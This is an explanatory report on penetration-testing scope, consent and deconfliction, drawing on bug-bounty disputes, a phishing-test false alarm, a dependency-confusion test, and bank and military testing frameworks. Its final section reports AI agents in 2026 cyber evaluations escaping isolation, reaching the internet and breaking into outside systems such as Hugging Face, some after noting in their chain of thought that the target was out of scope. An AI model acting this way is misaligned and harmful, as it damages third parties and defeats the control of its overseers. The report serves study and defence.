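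If one of those networks had belonged to a partner, the testers' program would have run there before anyone could ask for consent. Testers can reduce this risk by having the program check which network it is on and do nothing unless that network is on an approved list.

Red teams also use strangers' systems without breaking into them. In both the 2023 and the 2024 accounts, the testers disguised some of their traffic as visits to other organisations' websites, and the delivery service carrying it sent it to the testers' servers. The websites' owners had presumably not agreed to this, although the technique did not require access to their data. Strangers can also bring their own systems into a test, for example by installing a test package from a public software registry.

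### A supplier's key on a clinic laptop

Marsh Lane now orders a second test, which starts inside its network. The scope keeps its address lines and the three added sentences, and adds the clinic's laptops, listed by serial number. On an IT technician's laptop, the testers find a private key, a file that works like a password for remote logins. A settings file beside it links the key to an account called "support" at 198.51.100.25, the supplier's server that runs the booking page.

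The testers were allowed to find the key because the laptop is in scope and the rules permit them to look for passwords and keys. They should note where and when they found it and which account it belongs to, without copying it to more places than they need.

Next they need to find out who owns the server that the key opens. They can do this without contacting the server, by reading the settings file and the record of earlier connections on the laptop. The server's address is outside Marsh Lane's range, so under the scope they must leave it alone and inform the client's contact.

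Logging in briefly to see whether the key still works, as many testers would be tempted to do, would mean accessing the supplier's server, and the support account may give access to every clinic's appointments, not only Marsh Lane's. SSH, the usual protocol for such logins, also lets a program check whether a server would accept a key without completing the login. This is less intrusive, but it still sends a request to a machine whose owner has not agreed to the test, and the supplier's staff may see it as the start of an attack.

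So the testers phone the contact straight away, because a real intruder could use the key before the final report is delivered. CISA's team reported the web shell promptly for the same reason. Marsh Lane can then ask the supplier to replace the key and check whether anyone has misused it.

The supplier's administrator can find out what the login would have shown by looking up the support account's permissions, probably within minutes. If Marsh Lane wants a demonstration, the supplier can agree in writing to one login at a fixed time, with a supplier employee watching. If the supplier refuses both, the testers report that an intruder with this laptop would have had a key to the booking server, and that what the key gives access to is unknown. The clinic can still remove the key from the laptop.

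A key without a label is harder. Testers often find out what a key opens by trying it on every machine they can reach, and one of those may belong to the supplier. Marsh Lane can prevent this with one more sentence in the rules. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) prints a good model. Researchers gave an AI agent a login for a university's computer science networks and told it to "Use them only within the in-scope addresses above." Marsh Lane's version should also cover what the testers find:

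- Testers may use any password or key, whether the client supplied it or they found it, only on machines in scope.

The laptop could also have an open connection to the supplier's whole network, which the technician uses for remote support. A tester who scans everything the laptop can reach would then scan the supplier too, much as the gas utility's testers ran into its control system. Before scanning from a newly captured machine, testers should read its list of routes and open connections, exclude anything out of scope from the scan, and ask about private addresses they can't identify. This check takes a few minutes per machine. It can still miss a shared device that the client believes it owns, so PTES has testers ask administrators beforehand about systems on the network that belong to others.

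### How often do testers stray?

There seems to be no published figure for how often testers reach a system that nobody agreed to test. The testing company Rapid7 has the sort of data that could provide one, because its testers fill in a survey after each job. Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie* (2018) draws on 268 tests, but its stated topics are exploitable flaws, faulty settings and stolen logins. A later edition, based on 12 months of surveys, mentions the Coalfire arrests, which Rapid7 blames on a misunderstanding of the scope and legitimacy of testing, but it gives no count of similar cases.

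*Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study based on interviews with professional testers about their methods, notes that a red team's permitted scope can be as broad as the whole target company. With a scope that broad, even the testers may find it hard to decide whether they have gone outside it, since they have no list of permitted systems to compare with their log.

The known cases reached the public in unusual ways. Moulton's led to a lawsuit, Street told audiences about his mistake, and Sandia's researchers wanted to warn other testers. Other mistakes are less likely to become public. Testers who notice one may keep quiet about it, contracts often keep test results secret, and a stranger whose server receives a stray scan may assume it's one of the many that reach any machine on the internet. The published cases therefore can't show whether out-of-scope testing is rare.

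NIST recommends recording the target of every action, so a testing company could use a program to compare the targets in its logs with the signed scope and count the tests in which at least one fell outside it. The count would miss every case in which the scope itself included an address belonging to a third party. It also would not work for a job like Street's, where the testers choose which building to enter while standing outside.

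## When is the target allowed but the action not?

A tester who attacks only permitted machines can still break the rules. Suppose a tester at the fictional Marsh Lane Clinics finds a flaw in the clinics' website that exposes patients' letters. The website is in scope, so she may attack it, but the list of targets doesn't specify how many letters she may open or whether she may use a password she finds in one.

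Rules of engagement can limit what testers do to a permitted target in three ways. Limits on method bar certain techniques, such as denial of service or, in the Iowa case, forcing doors. They can also bar certain results, such as deleted records. Limits on depth set how far testers may go after the first break-in, for example whether they may log in with passwords they find or read customers' data. Limits on quantity set how much of a permitted action is enough, for example copying one record as proof instead of ten thousand.

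Methods are the easiest to limit because a client can name techniques beforehand. Even a routine scan can stop a fragile machine, so careful rules also ban outcomes such as outages and permanent changes, whatever tool the tester uses. Depth and quantity are harder to limit in advance because they depend on what the testers find.

Two public disputes about depth and quantity arose from bug bounty programmes, in which a company makes a standing offer to pay outside researchers who find and report flaws in its systems. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied the terms of these programmes and also call those terms rules of engagement. Elazari's *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2018) describes them as form contracts, which the company writes and the researcher accepts as they are. Unlike a hired tester, the researcher has no planning call in which to ask what the terms mean.

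### Keys from an Instagram server

In 2015 a friend told Wesley Wineberg, a security researcher, about an Instagram server that anyone on the internet could reach. The friend had already reported this to Facebook, which owned Instagram. Wineberg found a flaw that let him run his own commands on the server and reported it on 21 October. Facebook paid him $2,500 for it in November.

Wineberg also used the flaw to read a database of about 60 employees' accounts. The passwords were scrambled, but he cracked 12, including "changeme" and "instagram", and reported this a day after reporting the flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Facebook, Researcher Quarrel Over Instagram Hack*, he asked whether he should try to move on to the internal network, and Facebook closed off the server without replying. On 28 October Facebook told him that his report on the passwords was out of scope. He told Threatpost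 that it did not explain why.

In one of the server's configuration files, Wineberg found a pair of keys for Amazon's cloud storage. They let him see 82 storage containers, called buckets, but open only one. That bucket held a second pair of keys, which opened all 82. He downloaded several buckets, which gave him Instagram's source code, the private keys that prove the website's identity and the keys for signing its phone apps. He described this in a third report to Facebook, which refused to pay for it.

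On 1 December Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos, phoned the chief executive of Synack, a security company where Wineberg was a contractor. Wineberg had done the research in his own time, but Stamos said he had thought it was Synack's work. According to Wineberg, Stamos mentioned lawyers and the police, and wanted him to delete the data and never publish his findings. Stamos denied threatening legal action. Facebook said Wineberg could publish as long as he left out the confidential data.

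In the policy passage that SecurityWeek quotes, Facebook promised not to sue researchers or report them to the police if they gave it reasonable time to respond and made "a good faith effort to avoid privacy violations, destruction of data", and disruption of the service. The passage does not mention passwords, keys or how much proof to collect. Facebook had used nearly the same words since it launched the programme in 2011, when Softpedia's *Facebook Launches Security Bug Bounty Program* described the policy as one paragraph long.

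Sophos' *Facebook spars with researcher who says he found Instagram's million dollar bug* (2015) reports that Wineberg compared this with Microsoft's rules, which barred researchers from "moving beyond 'proof of concept' repro steps" on its servers. Under those rules, a researcher could show that a flaw gave administrator rights over a database but could not use those rights to run commands on the machine hosting it.

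Stamos argued that downloading the data was unauthorized and did not help Facebook fix anything. In his view, using Amazon's keys revealed no new flaw because they are supposed to open Amazon's storage. Many people who commented on his post were unconvinced, and their objection had merit. A key that opened one bucket led to a key that opened all of them, which is a serious weakness in how Instagram stored its secrets. But Wineberg had shown that weakness once he could list what the buckets contained. Downloading the contents added little proof and put copies of Instagram's most sensitive keys on an outsider's computer.

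The privacy rule does not fit the downloads well, since Facebook's own statement called what Wineberg took "private, non-user data". Stamos was also unclear about where Wineberg had crossed the line. He called everything up to the offer of $2,500 appropriate and in scope, yet he objected to the second report, which Wineberg had sent weeks before the payment. Kerner (2015), in *What Flap Over Reporting Instagram Flaw to Facebook Teaches Us*, credits Stamos with explaining clearly where the boundary lies, but Stamos gave that explanation in December, too late for Wineberg to follow it.

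Stamos promised to make the policy more explicit and admitted that Facebook had not handled the reports quickly enough. By 2026, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, had bug bounty *Terms & conditions* that barred researchers from "demonstrating additional risk", such as showing that a flaw could expose sensitive company data. The terms authorize testing but expressly exclude intentional access to company data. The wording describes Wineberg's third report almost exactly, although it is unclear when Meta adopted it or whether his case prompted it.

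### Three million dollars from Kraken

In June 2024 CertiK, which checks cryptocurrency software for flaws, found a bug at Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange. Kraken's system credited deposits that the sender had never completed, so an account holder could withdraw real cryptocurrency against them. CertiK's staff tested the bug for five days and withdrew nearly $3 million before they reported it. Kraken fixed it within an hour.

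Kraken refused to pay CertiK a bounty after CertiK exploited a bug to withdraw about $3 million. CoinDesk's *Kraken Says Hackers Turned to 'Extortion' After Exploiting Bug for $3M* (2024) lists the conditions that Kraken cited: researchers must exploit the minimum needed to prove the bug, return the assets and provide details of the flaw. Protos' *CertiK returns funds on its own terms after hacking Kraken for $3M* reports that Kraken's security chief, Nick Percoco, said CertiK's first message mentioned a discrepancy of only $4, and that this would have been enough for a bounty.

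According to BeInCrypto, CertiK wanted to find out whether an attacker could fake a deposit, whether the attacker could withdraw the fake money, and which safeguards a large withdrawal would trigger. A tester could answer the first two questions with a few dollars, but would need a large sum to answer the third. So the minimum amount of proof depends on what a tester is trying to prove, and Kraken's published conditions did not address that.

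CertiK's third question also gave it no clear point at which to stop testing. In replies to critics, reposted in Coinlive's *CertiK responded to the recent dispute with Kraken on the X platform*, CertiK said it had withdrawn nearly $3 million without triggering an alarm and still had not found the upper limit. On that reasoning, each withdrawal that nobody noticed was a reason to try a larger one. A client might well want to know whether its alarms work, but it would normally agree on a maximum sum and have a control team watching, whereas nobody at Kraken knew about CertiK's test.

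CertiK also argued that no customer had lost money because the deposits were "minted out of thin air". The deposits were fake, but the withdrawals came out of Kraken's own wallets. CertiK said it had not taken part in the bounty programme and had never asked for a bounty. This may answer the complaint that CertiK broke the programme's rules, but it weakens the company's claim to have had permission. Neither company mentioned another agreement that would have allowed CertiK to test Kraken's systems.

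Percoco then said the researchers had refused to return any of the money until Kraken estimated how much damage the bug could have done, which Kraken called extortion. CertiK denied refusing. It accused Kraken's security team of threatening individual CertiK employees and demanding that they repay the wrong amount within six hours, without giving them an address to send it to.

| Currency | Kraken asked for | CertiK said it returned |
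|---|---|---|
| Ether | 475.56 | 734.19 |
| USDT, a currency tied to the dollar | 907,400 | 29,001 |
| Monero | 1,089.79 | 1,021.10 |
| MATIC | 155,818 | none listed |

CertiK returned about 259 more ether than Kraken had asked for and about 878,000 fewer USDT. Ether traded at around $3,500 that week, so the extra ether, worth roughly $900,000, about made up for the missing USDT. The companies seem to have disagreed more about which currencies CertiK owed than about the total value. On 20 June Percoco confirmed that Kraken had received the funds, minus a small amount lost to fees, according to The Block's *CertiK says it found Kraken's bug and is transferring the funds back* (2024).

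CertiK later changed its position. In a statement on the dispute, it admitted "errors in judgment" and poor communication with Kraken, and said it had worked with outside lawyers to improve its internal processes. Kraken seems to have kept its limit on how far researchers may go. Its 2024 blog post, reprinted in Cryptohopper's *Kraken Bug Bounty program patches isolated bug*, expected them to "exploit only what is needed to prove a security vulnerability". Kraken's *Bug Bounty Program Overview* contained the same words in 2026.

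### Does silence mean yes?

Wineberg said in his defence that he could find nothing in Facebook's policy that forbade what he did. His argument has some merit, because Microsoft's rules showed that a company could write down such a limit, and courts often read an unclear form contract against the party that wrote it. Engadget's *Facebook accuses bug hunter of unethical behavior* (2015) reports that Wineberg also pointed out that some companies, such as Tumblr, are more likely to pay researchers who dig deeper to show a flaw's impact. A researcher who stops early may therefore lose money at one company and avoid trouble at another.

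But no list of bans can be complete. The passage from Facebook's policy does not forbid selling Instagram's source code to a competitor, but nobody would conclude that Facebook allowed it. Under the law, too, an action tends to be unauthorized unless someone has permitted it. The Oregon judges in the Schwartz case, for example, expected a contractor who wanted to do something against company policy to ask for an exception first.

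Facebook's policy also can't be read as permitting only the actions it states, because the passage names none. On that reading, Wineberg's first break-in would have been as unauthorized as his downloads, yet Facebook paid him for the break-in and Stamos called it ethical.

In practice, both sides interpreted the offer by its purpose, which was to find flaws so that Facebook could fix them. Running a harmless command on the server clearly served that purpose, and downloading several buckets barely did. Purpose does not settle every case, however. CertiK could argue that Kraken needed to know its alarms had failed, and Kraken could reply that it had never invited anyone to test them this way.

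When the rules don't cover an action, bounty researchers, like hired testers, should ask first and wait for the answer. Waiting may delay a tester by a few days, but a client can't undo the copying of its data. Kraken's policy now requires researchers to notify the company before they do anything the policy does not address. It does not specify whether they must then wait for approval, though Kraken could easily add that.

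Asking for permission works only if somebody answers. Wineberg asked Facebook about going further and, by his account, got no reply. Stamos said his team handled hundreds of reports a day, and Kraken received 434 reports in a year and paid for 26, so a bounty researcher's question can easily get lost. Hired testers are better off because their rules of engagement name a contact. Those rules should also state that a tester who gets no reply does not have permission.

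### Writing the limits down

Published bounty terms now deal with depth in more detail than Facebook's did in 2015:

| Question | Meta, 2026 | Kraken, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much proof may a researcher collect? | Proof from the researcher's own, test or consenting accounts, without demonstrating additional risk | Only what is needed to prove the flaw |
| What if other people's data turn up? | Stop, tell Meta what the data were | Stop, describe the data without sending them |
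| When must the researcher delete data? | Immediately after telling Meta | Once Kraken confirms that it has the report |
| What counts as authorized? | Testing of listed products, but not intentional access to company data | Research that follows the policy |

A template for such programmes, *draft core terms GLOBAL*, similarly requires researchers to take only the data they need to demonstrate a flaw, and to stop and report at once if they come across user data.

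These terms suit strangers, whom a company has good reason to restrict. A client may want hired testers to go further, because it is paying to learn how much damage an intruder could do. Their contract therefore has to specify how far they may go and when they must stop and ask.

Suppose the flaw in Marsh Lane's website lets a patient open someone else's letter by changing a number in a page's address. Before the test, the clinic creates two invented patients. The testers log in as one and open the other's letter, which proves the flaw without revealing anything about a real patient's health. If the invented patients' letters are numbered 18,204 and 18,205, there are probably about 18,000 earlier ones. The clinic's administrator can confirm the figure, so the testers do not need to open the real letters.

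If the clinic also wants to know whether it would notice a mass download, it can load 5,000 invented letters into the system. The testers download 10, then 100, then 1,000 and finally all 5,000, stopping at the first alarm. This tests the same kind of thing as CertiK's large withdrawals, but with an agreed limit and no real data.

The rules for Marsh Lane's second test already let testers use the passwords they find on any machine in scope. The clinic could also require a pause before the steps where a mistake would do the most harm, such as opening an employee's mailbox, entering the real patient database or changing a setting. The testers would describe the next step to their contact and wait for written approval. Each pause slows the test and may make it less realistic, so a client that wants a convincing imitation of an intruder should choose few pauses and have someone ready to answer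 at night.

Rules on return and deletion also need detail. Meta requires immediate deletion, which protects the people whose data the tester saw but leaves the tester without a copy if the company later disputes what was taken. A log of file names, sizes and times would help settle that dispute without the tester keeping the data. If a test involves money, the log should list every transaction, and the parties should agree beforehand on the currency, address and deadline for returning it. CertiK gave Kraken many deposit addresses but no complete list of transactions.

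Deletion is also hard to check. Wineberg said he had deleted everything he took from Instagram's storage, and Facebook replaced the affected keys anyway. A client can't search testers' computers for a forgotten backup, so it should plan to replace any password or key they copy.

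## How do defenders, police and bystanders tell a test from an attack?

Testers who follow every rule can still look like criminals, because a good test uses the same phishing emails, programs and stolen passwords as a real attack. Defenders can often work out from the traces what an intruder did, but rarely whether anyone authorized it. To find that out they have to ask someone who knows, which is the first step in deconfliction.

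### From the alert to the answer

The fictional Marsh Lane Clinics orders a secret test of its internal network. The control team consists of the chief information officer, who leads it, and the IT manager, who is included because she hears about every serious security alert. Both have the mobile number of the testers' team leader and called it once before the test to check that it worked. The testers log the time, source, target, tool and command for everything they do.

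One summer evening an analyst, who knows nothing about the test, notices someone logging in to the records server from a workstation at reception. The question then travels up and back down:

1. The analyst reports the login to the IT manager, as she would report any suspected break-in, with the time (21:52), the two machines and the account.
2. The IT manager phones these details to the testers' team leader and doesn't mention the test to the analyst.
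3. The team leader searches the log for that one event. The testers' laptops record Universal Time, an hour behind British summer time, so he looks for 20:52.
4. He answers that the login was theirs, that it wasn't, or that he can't tell.
5. The control team decides what to tell the analyst and whether the test should stop.

The team leader should say yes only when every detail matches the log entry. If the testers did use the reception workstation that evening but recorded no login to the records server, he should say he can't tell, because a real intruder could have followed them through a door they opened or been there before them. A wrong "no" would make the clinic spend a night chasing its own testers, but a wrong "yes" is much worse because it would lead the clinic to ignore a real intruder. The clinic should treat "can't tell" as an attack.

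If the login was the testers', the control team can let the analyst carry on, since the clinic is paying to learn how she responds. The team needs to step in only if her response would do harm, for example if she is about to disconnect the records server just before the clinics open.

If the login was not the testers', the IT manager tells them to stop, but programs they left on the clinic's machines will keep running and contacting them. The team leader should confirm what his team has switched off and list what remains, so the analyst can set those traces aside and look for the ones someone else left.

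This works only if the analyst's report reaches someone in the control team before it reaches anyone outside the clinic. If she first calls the police or the supplier of the records software, the control team may learn of the alert too late to respond.

### Whom to tell

Telling people about a test makes it less realistic, but people who aren't told may respond as they would to a real attack. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the European Commission's technical standards for tests of important banks, justifies secrecy by saying that security staff who expected a test would be "more observant and alert" than on a normal day.

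That argument is strong for the people whose reactions the client wants to measure and much weaker for everyone else:

| Who might be told | What the client loses by telling them | What they may do if they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who watch the network | It no longer learns whether they would notice an intruder | Shut down important servers |
| A supplier's head of security | The supplier may watch more closely or fix weaknesses first | Block the client, or report a crime |
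| A senior police officer | Little, if the officer doesn't warn the patrols | Arrest the testers |
| The owner of a name that testers borrow | Usually nothing | Warn the public about an attack |

A client can also warn people without telling them everything. It can tell a supplier that a test will take place some time this year, or give one person in each outside organisation the dates and a phone number. The officials in Iowa who chose not to warn the police do not seem to have considered a partial warning.

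### A fake login page in Michigan

Democratic campaigns in the United States use a tool called VoteBuilder to find and target voters, and its database holds information on tens of millions of people. In August 2018, two technology companies noticed a copy of VoteBuilder's login page, apparently built to collect passwords, according to WHYY's *DNC reports attempted cyberattack to feds, says no compromise of voter database*. In *Democratic National Committee Thought it was Under Attack*, Sjouwerman (2018) credits the security firm Lookout with raising the alarm.

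On Tuesday 21 August, according to The Washington Times (2018), the Democratic National Committee (DNC) reported the page to the FBI as an attack in progress. The next day its chief security officer, Bob Lord, briefed party officials and publicly criticised the Trump administration for failing to protect the political process.

Good (2018), in *DNC now says earlier attempt to hack voter database an unauthorized phishing*, reports that the DNC backtracked late that night and called the episode a test, though it could not yet name the tester. Lord's statement, which Sophos (2018) reproduces, attributed the page to a "third party" and said that neither the DNC, VoteBuilder nor their vendors had authorized it.

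The client turned out to be the Michigan Democratic Party. Its chairman, Brandon Dillon, acknowledged "our misstep" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says 'Hacking Attempt' Was Just a Phishing Test*. Accounts differ on who carried out the test. Barrow's *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (2018) attributes it to a technology company that the Michigan party had hired, while MPR News' *DNC says attempted cyberattack wasn't Russia. It was a test from Michigan* (2018) attributes it to friendly volunteers.

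The Michigan party could agree to a test of its own staff, but it had no right to imitate the DNC's login page. The DNC had nobody to ask whether the page was a test, because it hadn't ordered one and so had no control team. It still worked out that the page was a test in a day or two, much faster than the Pentagon traced the Army's fake retirement-plan email in 2014.

Keeping the test secret from Lord gained the testers almost nothing. If the Michigan party wanted to know whether its own people would type their passwords into a false page, it made no difference whether he knew. Calling him beforehand would have spared the FBI a false report and Lord a public accusation. When Lookout called, he could also have told the company that the page was harmless, without telling anyone in Michigan. Outside companies spotted the page quickly, a result of the test that nobody had planned.

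### Malware written by an intern

On 14 April 2022 the software security company Snyk listed gxm-reference-web-auth-server as malicious. The package was on npm, a public registry of ready-made JavaScript code. Snyk's analysts saw that installing the package automatically started a script and that it contained an encrypted file. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting gxm-reference-web-auth-server package* (2022) describes malware that hides itself and then installs a trojan, a program that does an attacker's work on the victim's machine.

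The package seemed to rely on a trick called dependency confusion. As the security company ReversingLabs explains, many companies write packages for their own use and keep them in a private registry. Some installation tools look in both the private and the public registry and take whichever package has the higher version number. An attacker who learns the name of a private package can publish a false one under the same name with a higher version number, then wait for the company's machines to fetch it.

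Researchers at JFrog, which sells package management tools, found more of these packages under four account names that imitate large German companies: bertelsmannnpm, boschnodemodules, stihlnodemodules and dbschenkernpm. The Hacker News (2022) reported that JFrog thought the packages came either from a sophisticated attacker or from a "very aggressive" penetration test.

On 10 May the German security company Code White thanked Snyk on Twitter for its analysis and explained that the "malicious actor" was one of its interns, researching dependency confusion for the firm's attack simulations, according to The Record's *How a pentester's attempt to be 'as realistic as possible'* (2022). Code White's chief executive, David Elze, said the affected companies had hired the firm to do this, though he wouldn't name them.

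By then, three security companies had spent time on the packages, and 26 days had passed since Snyk's listing. JFrog's researchers suspected a test but couldn't confirm it, because nothing in the code could prove that Bertelsmann had agreed to one. JFrog's *Npm Supply Chain Attack Targets Germany-based Companies with Dangerous Backdoor Malware* records that the packages under the Bertelsmann name, which were part of the test, were gone from npm on 3 May, a day after JFrog reported them.

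Secrecy made more sense here than in Michigan. A company that uses Snyk's or JFrog's products relies on them to catch packages like these, so warning the two firms beforehand could have spoiled the test. But that reason was much weaker once Snyk published its analysis in late April. Code White could have contacted Snyk privately then and asked it to keep the clients' names confidential.

Code White could also have given its clients a list of file fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two different files will practically never have the same one. A defender at Bosch who found a suspicious package could then have asked the control team whether its fingerprint was on the list and got a firm answer in minutes.

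Anyone could install the packages from the public registry, though their names were so specific that a stranger was unlikely to do so by accident. It is unclear whether Code White's program checked that it was on a client's machine before it did anything else. If it didn't, Snyk's label of "malicious" was fair, because the code would have worked the same way on a stranger's computer.

### How banks are tested in secret

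Financial regulators have done more than anyone else to settle in advance who may know about a test. The British scheme, CBEST, had its tenth anniversary in 2024 (Bank of England, *2024 CBEST Thematic*, 2024). It tests large financial firms with attacks modelled on those of real criminals and spies. A regulator can ask for a test as part of its normal supervision or after an incident, and a Control Group inside the firm represents it in the test (Bank of England, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*).

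STAR-FS, a related British scheme, includes an optional review of the firm's own threat intelligence work. The review belongs to the early, intelligence-gathering phase, but the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024) postpones it until after the simulated attack so that staff outside the Control Group don't guess what is coming.

The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a similar framework for the EU called TIBER-EU. When the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms, the Commission modelled its technical standards on TIBER-EU. The standards came into force in July 2025. They require an attack of at least 12 weeks on live systems. Only the control team, the bank's management body, the testers, the company that supplies intelligence about likely attackers, and the public authority in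 charge may know about the test. That authority appoints test managers, and the control team must consult them before telling any defender about the test.

Running a control team takes a lot of work. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) says the team should be as small as possible but include a senior executive and a leader who has a stand-in at all times. It calls for the leader to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase of 14 or 15 weeks, or between 140 and 450 hours in total. Marsh Lane could not spare that much time, and its two-person team would have to fit the job around their normal work.

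The control team should let the defenders raise the alarm inside the bank, because the test partly measures their response. The team intervenes when the alarm would harm the business or reach outsiders. The ECB gives three examples of escalation getting out of control: the defenders shut down critical servers, someone reports the incident to the bank's supervisor, or someone files a police report. The control team's leader should then pause the test and deal with the problem while disclosing as little as possible.

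The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) therefore calls for trusted contacts at the top of the bank's incident reporting chain, where they can stop a call to the police or a national response team before anyone makes it. Marsh Lane's IT manager holds the same position in its reporting chain.

Banks have a reason to keep a test secret even when that becomes inconvenient. At the end, the authority attests that the test met the requirements, and it may refuse to do so if the control team inappropriately told the defenders. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020) had the authority confirm that, to the best of its knowledge, the defenders had not known. A control team leader who tells an alarmed colleague the truth could therefore be risking months of work. The 2025 standards reduce that pressure by involving the test managers. When staff detect the test, the control team proposes a way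 to continue in secret, and the test managers approve it.

The framework and the Commission's standards differ slightly on when a test can be stopped. Under the framework, the control team may halt a test at any time over concerns about damage to a system. The standards let the leader suspend it in "exceptional circumstances" that put data, equipment or important services at risk. If the test can't continue any other way, the authority may let testers and defenders carry on openly together. A leader who reads only the standards might wait longer than the framework requires, so the framework's lower threshold seems safer to follow.

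Once the attack phase is over, the leader must tell the defenders that it took place. The defenders have ten weeks to match the testers' account of each step with their own log entries. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests searching all the logs this way to find attack steps that left traces but raised no alarm. Looking for suspicious entries that match none of the testers' steps would also be worthwhile, since they may come from a real intruder.

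### What the standards mean by "out-of-scope"

The Commission's standards prohibit the "unauthorised inclusion of out-of-scope systems" by testers, and the ECB wants the same ban in the testers' contract. The ban covers only unauthorised inclusion, and another article lets the control team leader and the test managers approve changes to the scope and the target systems during the test. They can add another of the bank's own servers this way, but they can't consent to tests on a system that belongs to someone else, and the clause doesn't mention this limit.

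To set the scope of these tests, the bank lists its critical functions, such as payments, and the systems that support them. But the ECB lets testers use the bank's entire IT infrastructure to reach those systems, so a branch laptop may be missing from the list and still be a permitted target. The ban has to mean systems outside the bank's infrastructure, or ones the bank has specifically excluded, but the standards don't define it.

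Suppliers are the hardest case, as they were for Marsh Lane's booking page. The scope document must name the supplier of every outsourced system in the test and the countries where the system is used, so the control team knows whom to ask. The ECB recommends that banks write permission to test into their supplier contracts. It also lets the control team include a few of the supplier's staff, who can tell the team when their colleagues notice the simulated attack.

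The standards require the control team to ensure that testers use "scope and date kill switches". They don't define the term, but it presumably means that tools shut themselves off outside the agreed network or after the agreed end date. Such a switch would have protected anyone who installed one of Code White's packages by mistake.

### One headquarters that knows about every test

The US Defense Department has a safeguard that the bank schemes lack. Instruction 8585.01 (DoD, 2024) requires every organisation that tests the department's networks to report its activities so that others can distinguish them from the activities of real adversaries. Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, tracks the red teams' activities and resolves confusion where needed. Defenders can therefore refer questions up the chain to people who know about tests that the defenders'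 own unit did not order.

Secrecy below that level is as strict as in Europe. When a red team assesses a working network, only trusted agents know what it is doing. They sign a non-disclosure agreement before receiving any information, and without authorization they may not reveal when an operation starts or ends, or which addresses, accounts, targets and techniques the team uses. After the test, the unit must destroy any notes that list the red team's addresses and signatures, so that defenders can't recognise the same team by its old traces. This keeps the next test realistic, but it also removes a quick way to rule out a real attack.

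The department can do this because it controls the networks, the testers and the defenders. The National Security Agency certifies the red teams and Cyber Command accredits them. Even so, the rules may not cover a commander who sends his own staff a fake email, as one did in 2014.

### Who still has to guess

None of these schemes gives the police a way to check whether a break-in is a test. The ECB's guidance for control teams treats a police report as something to contain, which works as long as the report starts inside the bank. But the Commission's standards also call for testers with physical break-in skills, and a passer-by who sees someone climbing through a branch window will call the police before the bank. The officers who arrive will have only the authorization letter and the phone numbers on it to go on, as the deputies in Iowa did.

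Companies whose names testers borrow are in a similar position. The testers' plan for a European bank must state the ethical limits on tricking people, but the standards don't require permission from a delivery firm whose emails the testers imitate. The procedure also gives no role to public registries, hosting companies or security researchers, though they are often the first to notice a fake page or package. A supplier's subcontractors have no role either, unless the supplier involves them.

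A national response team or police unit could hold a sealed notice for each test, listing the dates, the testers' addresses, the file fingerprints and a number to call. Nobody would open it unless an officer or a security company asked about something that matched. If the Michigan party had filed such a notice, Lookout could have learned that it had found a test before the DNC called the FBI.

The drawback is that such a collection would show criminals which organisations were under test and when their defenders might mistake an attack for an exercise. An attacker could also pose as a researcher and send in questions. The office would have to check who was asking, answer only about the exact file or address they asked about, and keep someone on duty at all hours.

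## Which of these failures have appeared with AI agents?

In July and August 2026, several AI developers and a government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during security tests. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own actions and carries them out with tools. The disclosures include clear cases of agents attacking the wrong target, crossing into connected systems and taking forbidden actions. Unclear instructions contributed to some of these cases. None of the disclosures describes a test that relied on invalid permission from a client, or a permitted test that defenders mistook for a real attack, although some incidents came close.

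The developers and the institute ran these tests on practice systems to measure how well their models could attack. Most were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The evaluators acted as both client and testing company, and the written instructions to the model, called the prompt, took the place of the scope and the rules of engagement. The evaluators also switched off some safeguards that the public versions of the models have. The incidents therefore show what can go wrong with an agent, but not how often it would happen in a commercial test.

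### The tests and their instructions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar break-in by one of its models in Irregular's tests, and The Record reports that Meta's models also reached the internet during Irregular's tests.

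OpenAI's own tests led to a much larger intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many found ways to reach the internet and one another, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

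The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

| Tests | Instructions to the agents | Did the agents register the boundary? | Whose error came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's environments | It is a simulation without internet access; no limits on where to look | In five of six runs they concluded that a target was real, and in one they stopped | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access |
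| OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym | Use only one named flaw in the target program | Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope; most went on | OpenAI missed early warnings; the agents then broke out of their isolation |
| AISI's simulated networks | Lists of networks in scope and of some excluded systems; no rule on using the internet | Uncertain | AISI left the internet open without saying what it was for |

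The third column is based on the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Evaluators can read this text, whereas nobody has a similar record of what DeMercurio and Wynn were thinking in the courthouse. The evidence is imperfect because a model can act on something it never writes down. There can also be too much of it to read. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so they left most of the reading to another AI model, which they caught in several errors.

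### Invalid permission

In each of these tests, the people who gave the orders owned the practice systems, and nobody claimed the right to permit an attack on Hugging Face or on a stranger's website. The reports contain no such case, probably because they come from developers that test on their own practice systems and have no client who could sign for someone else's building or server, as the Iowa court officials did.

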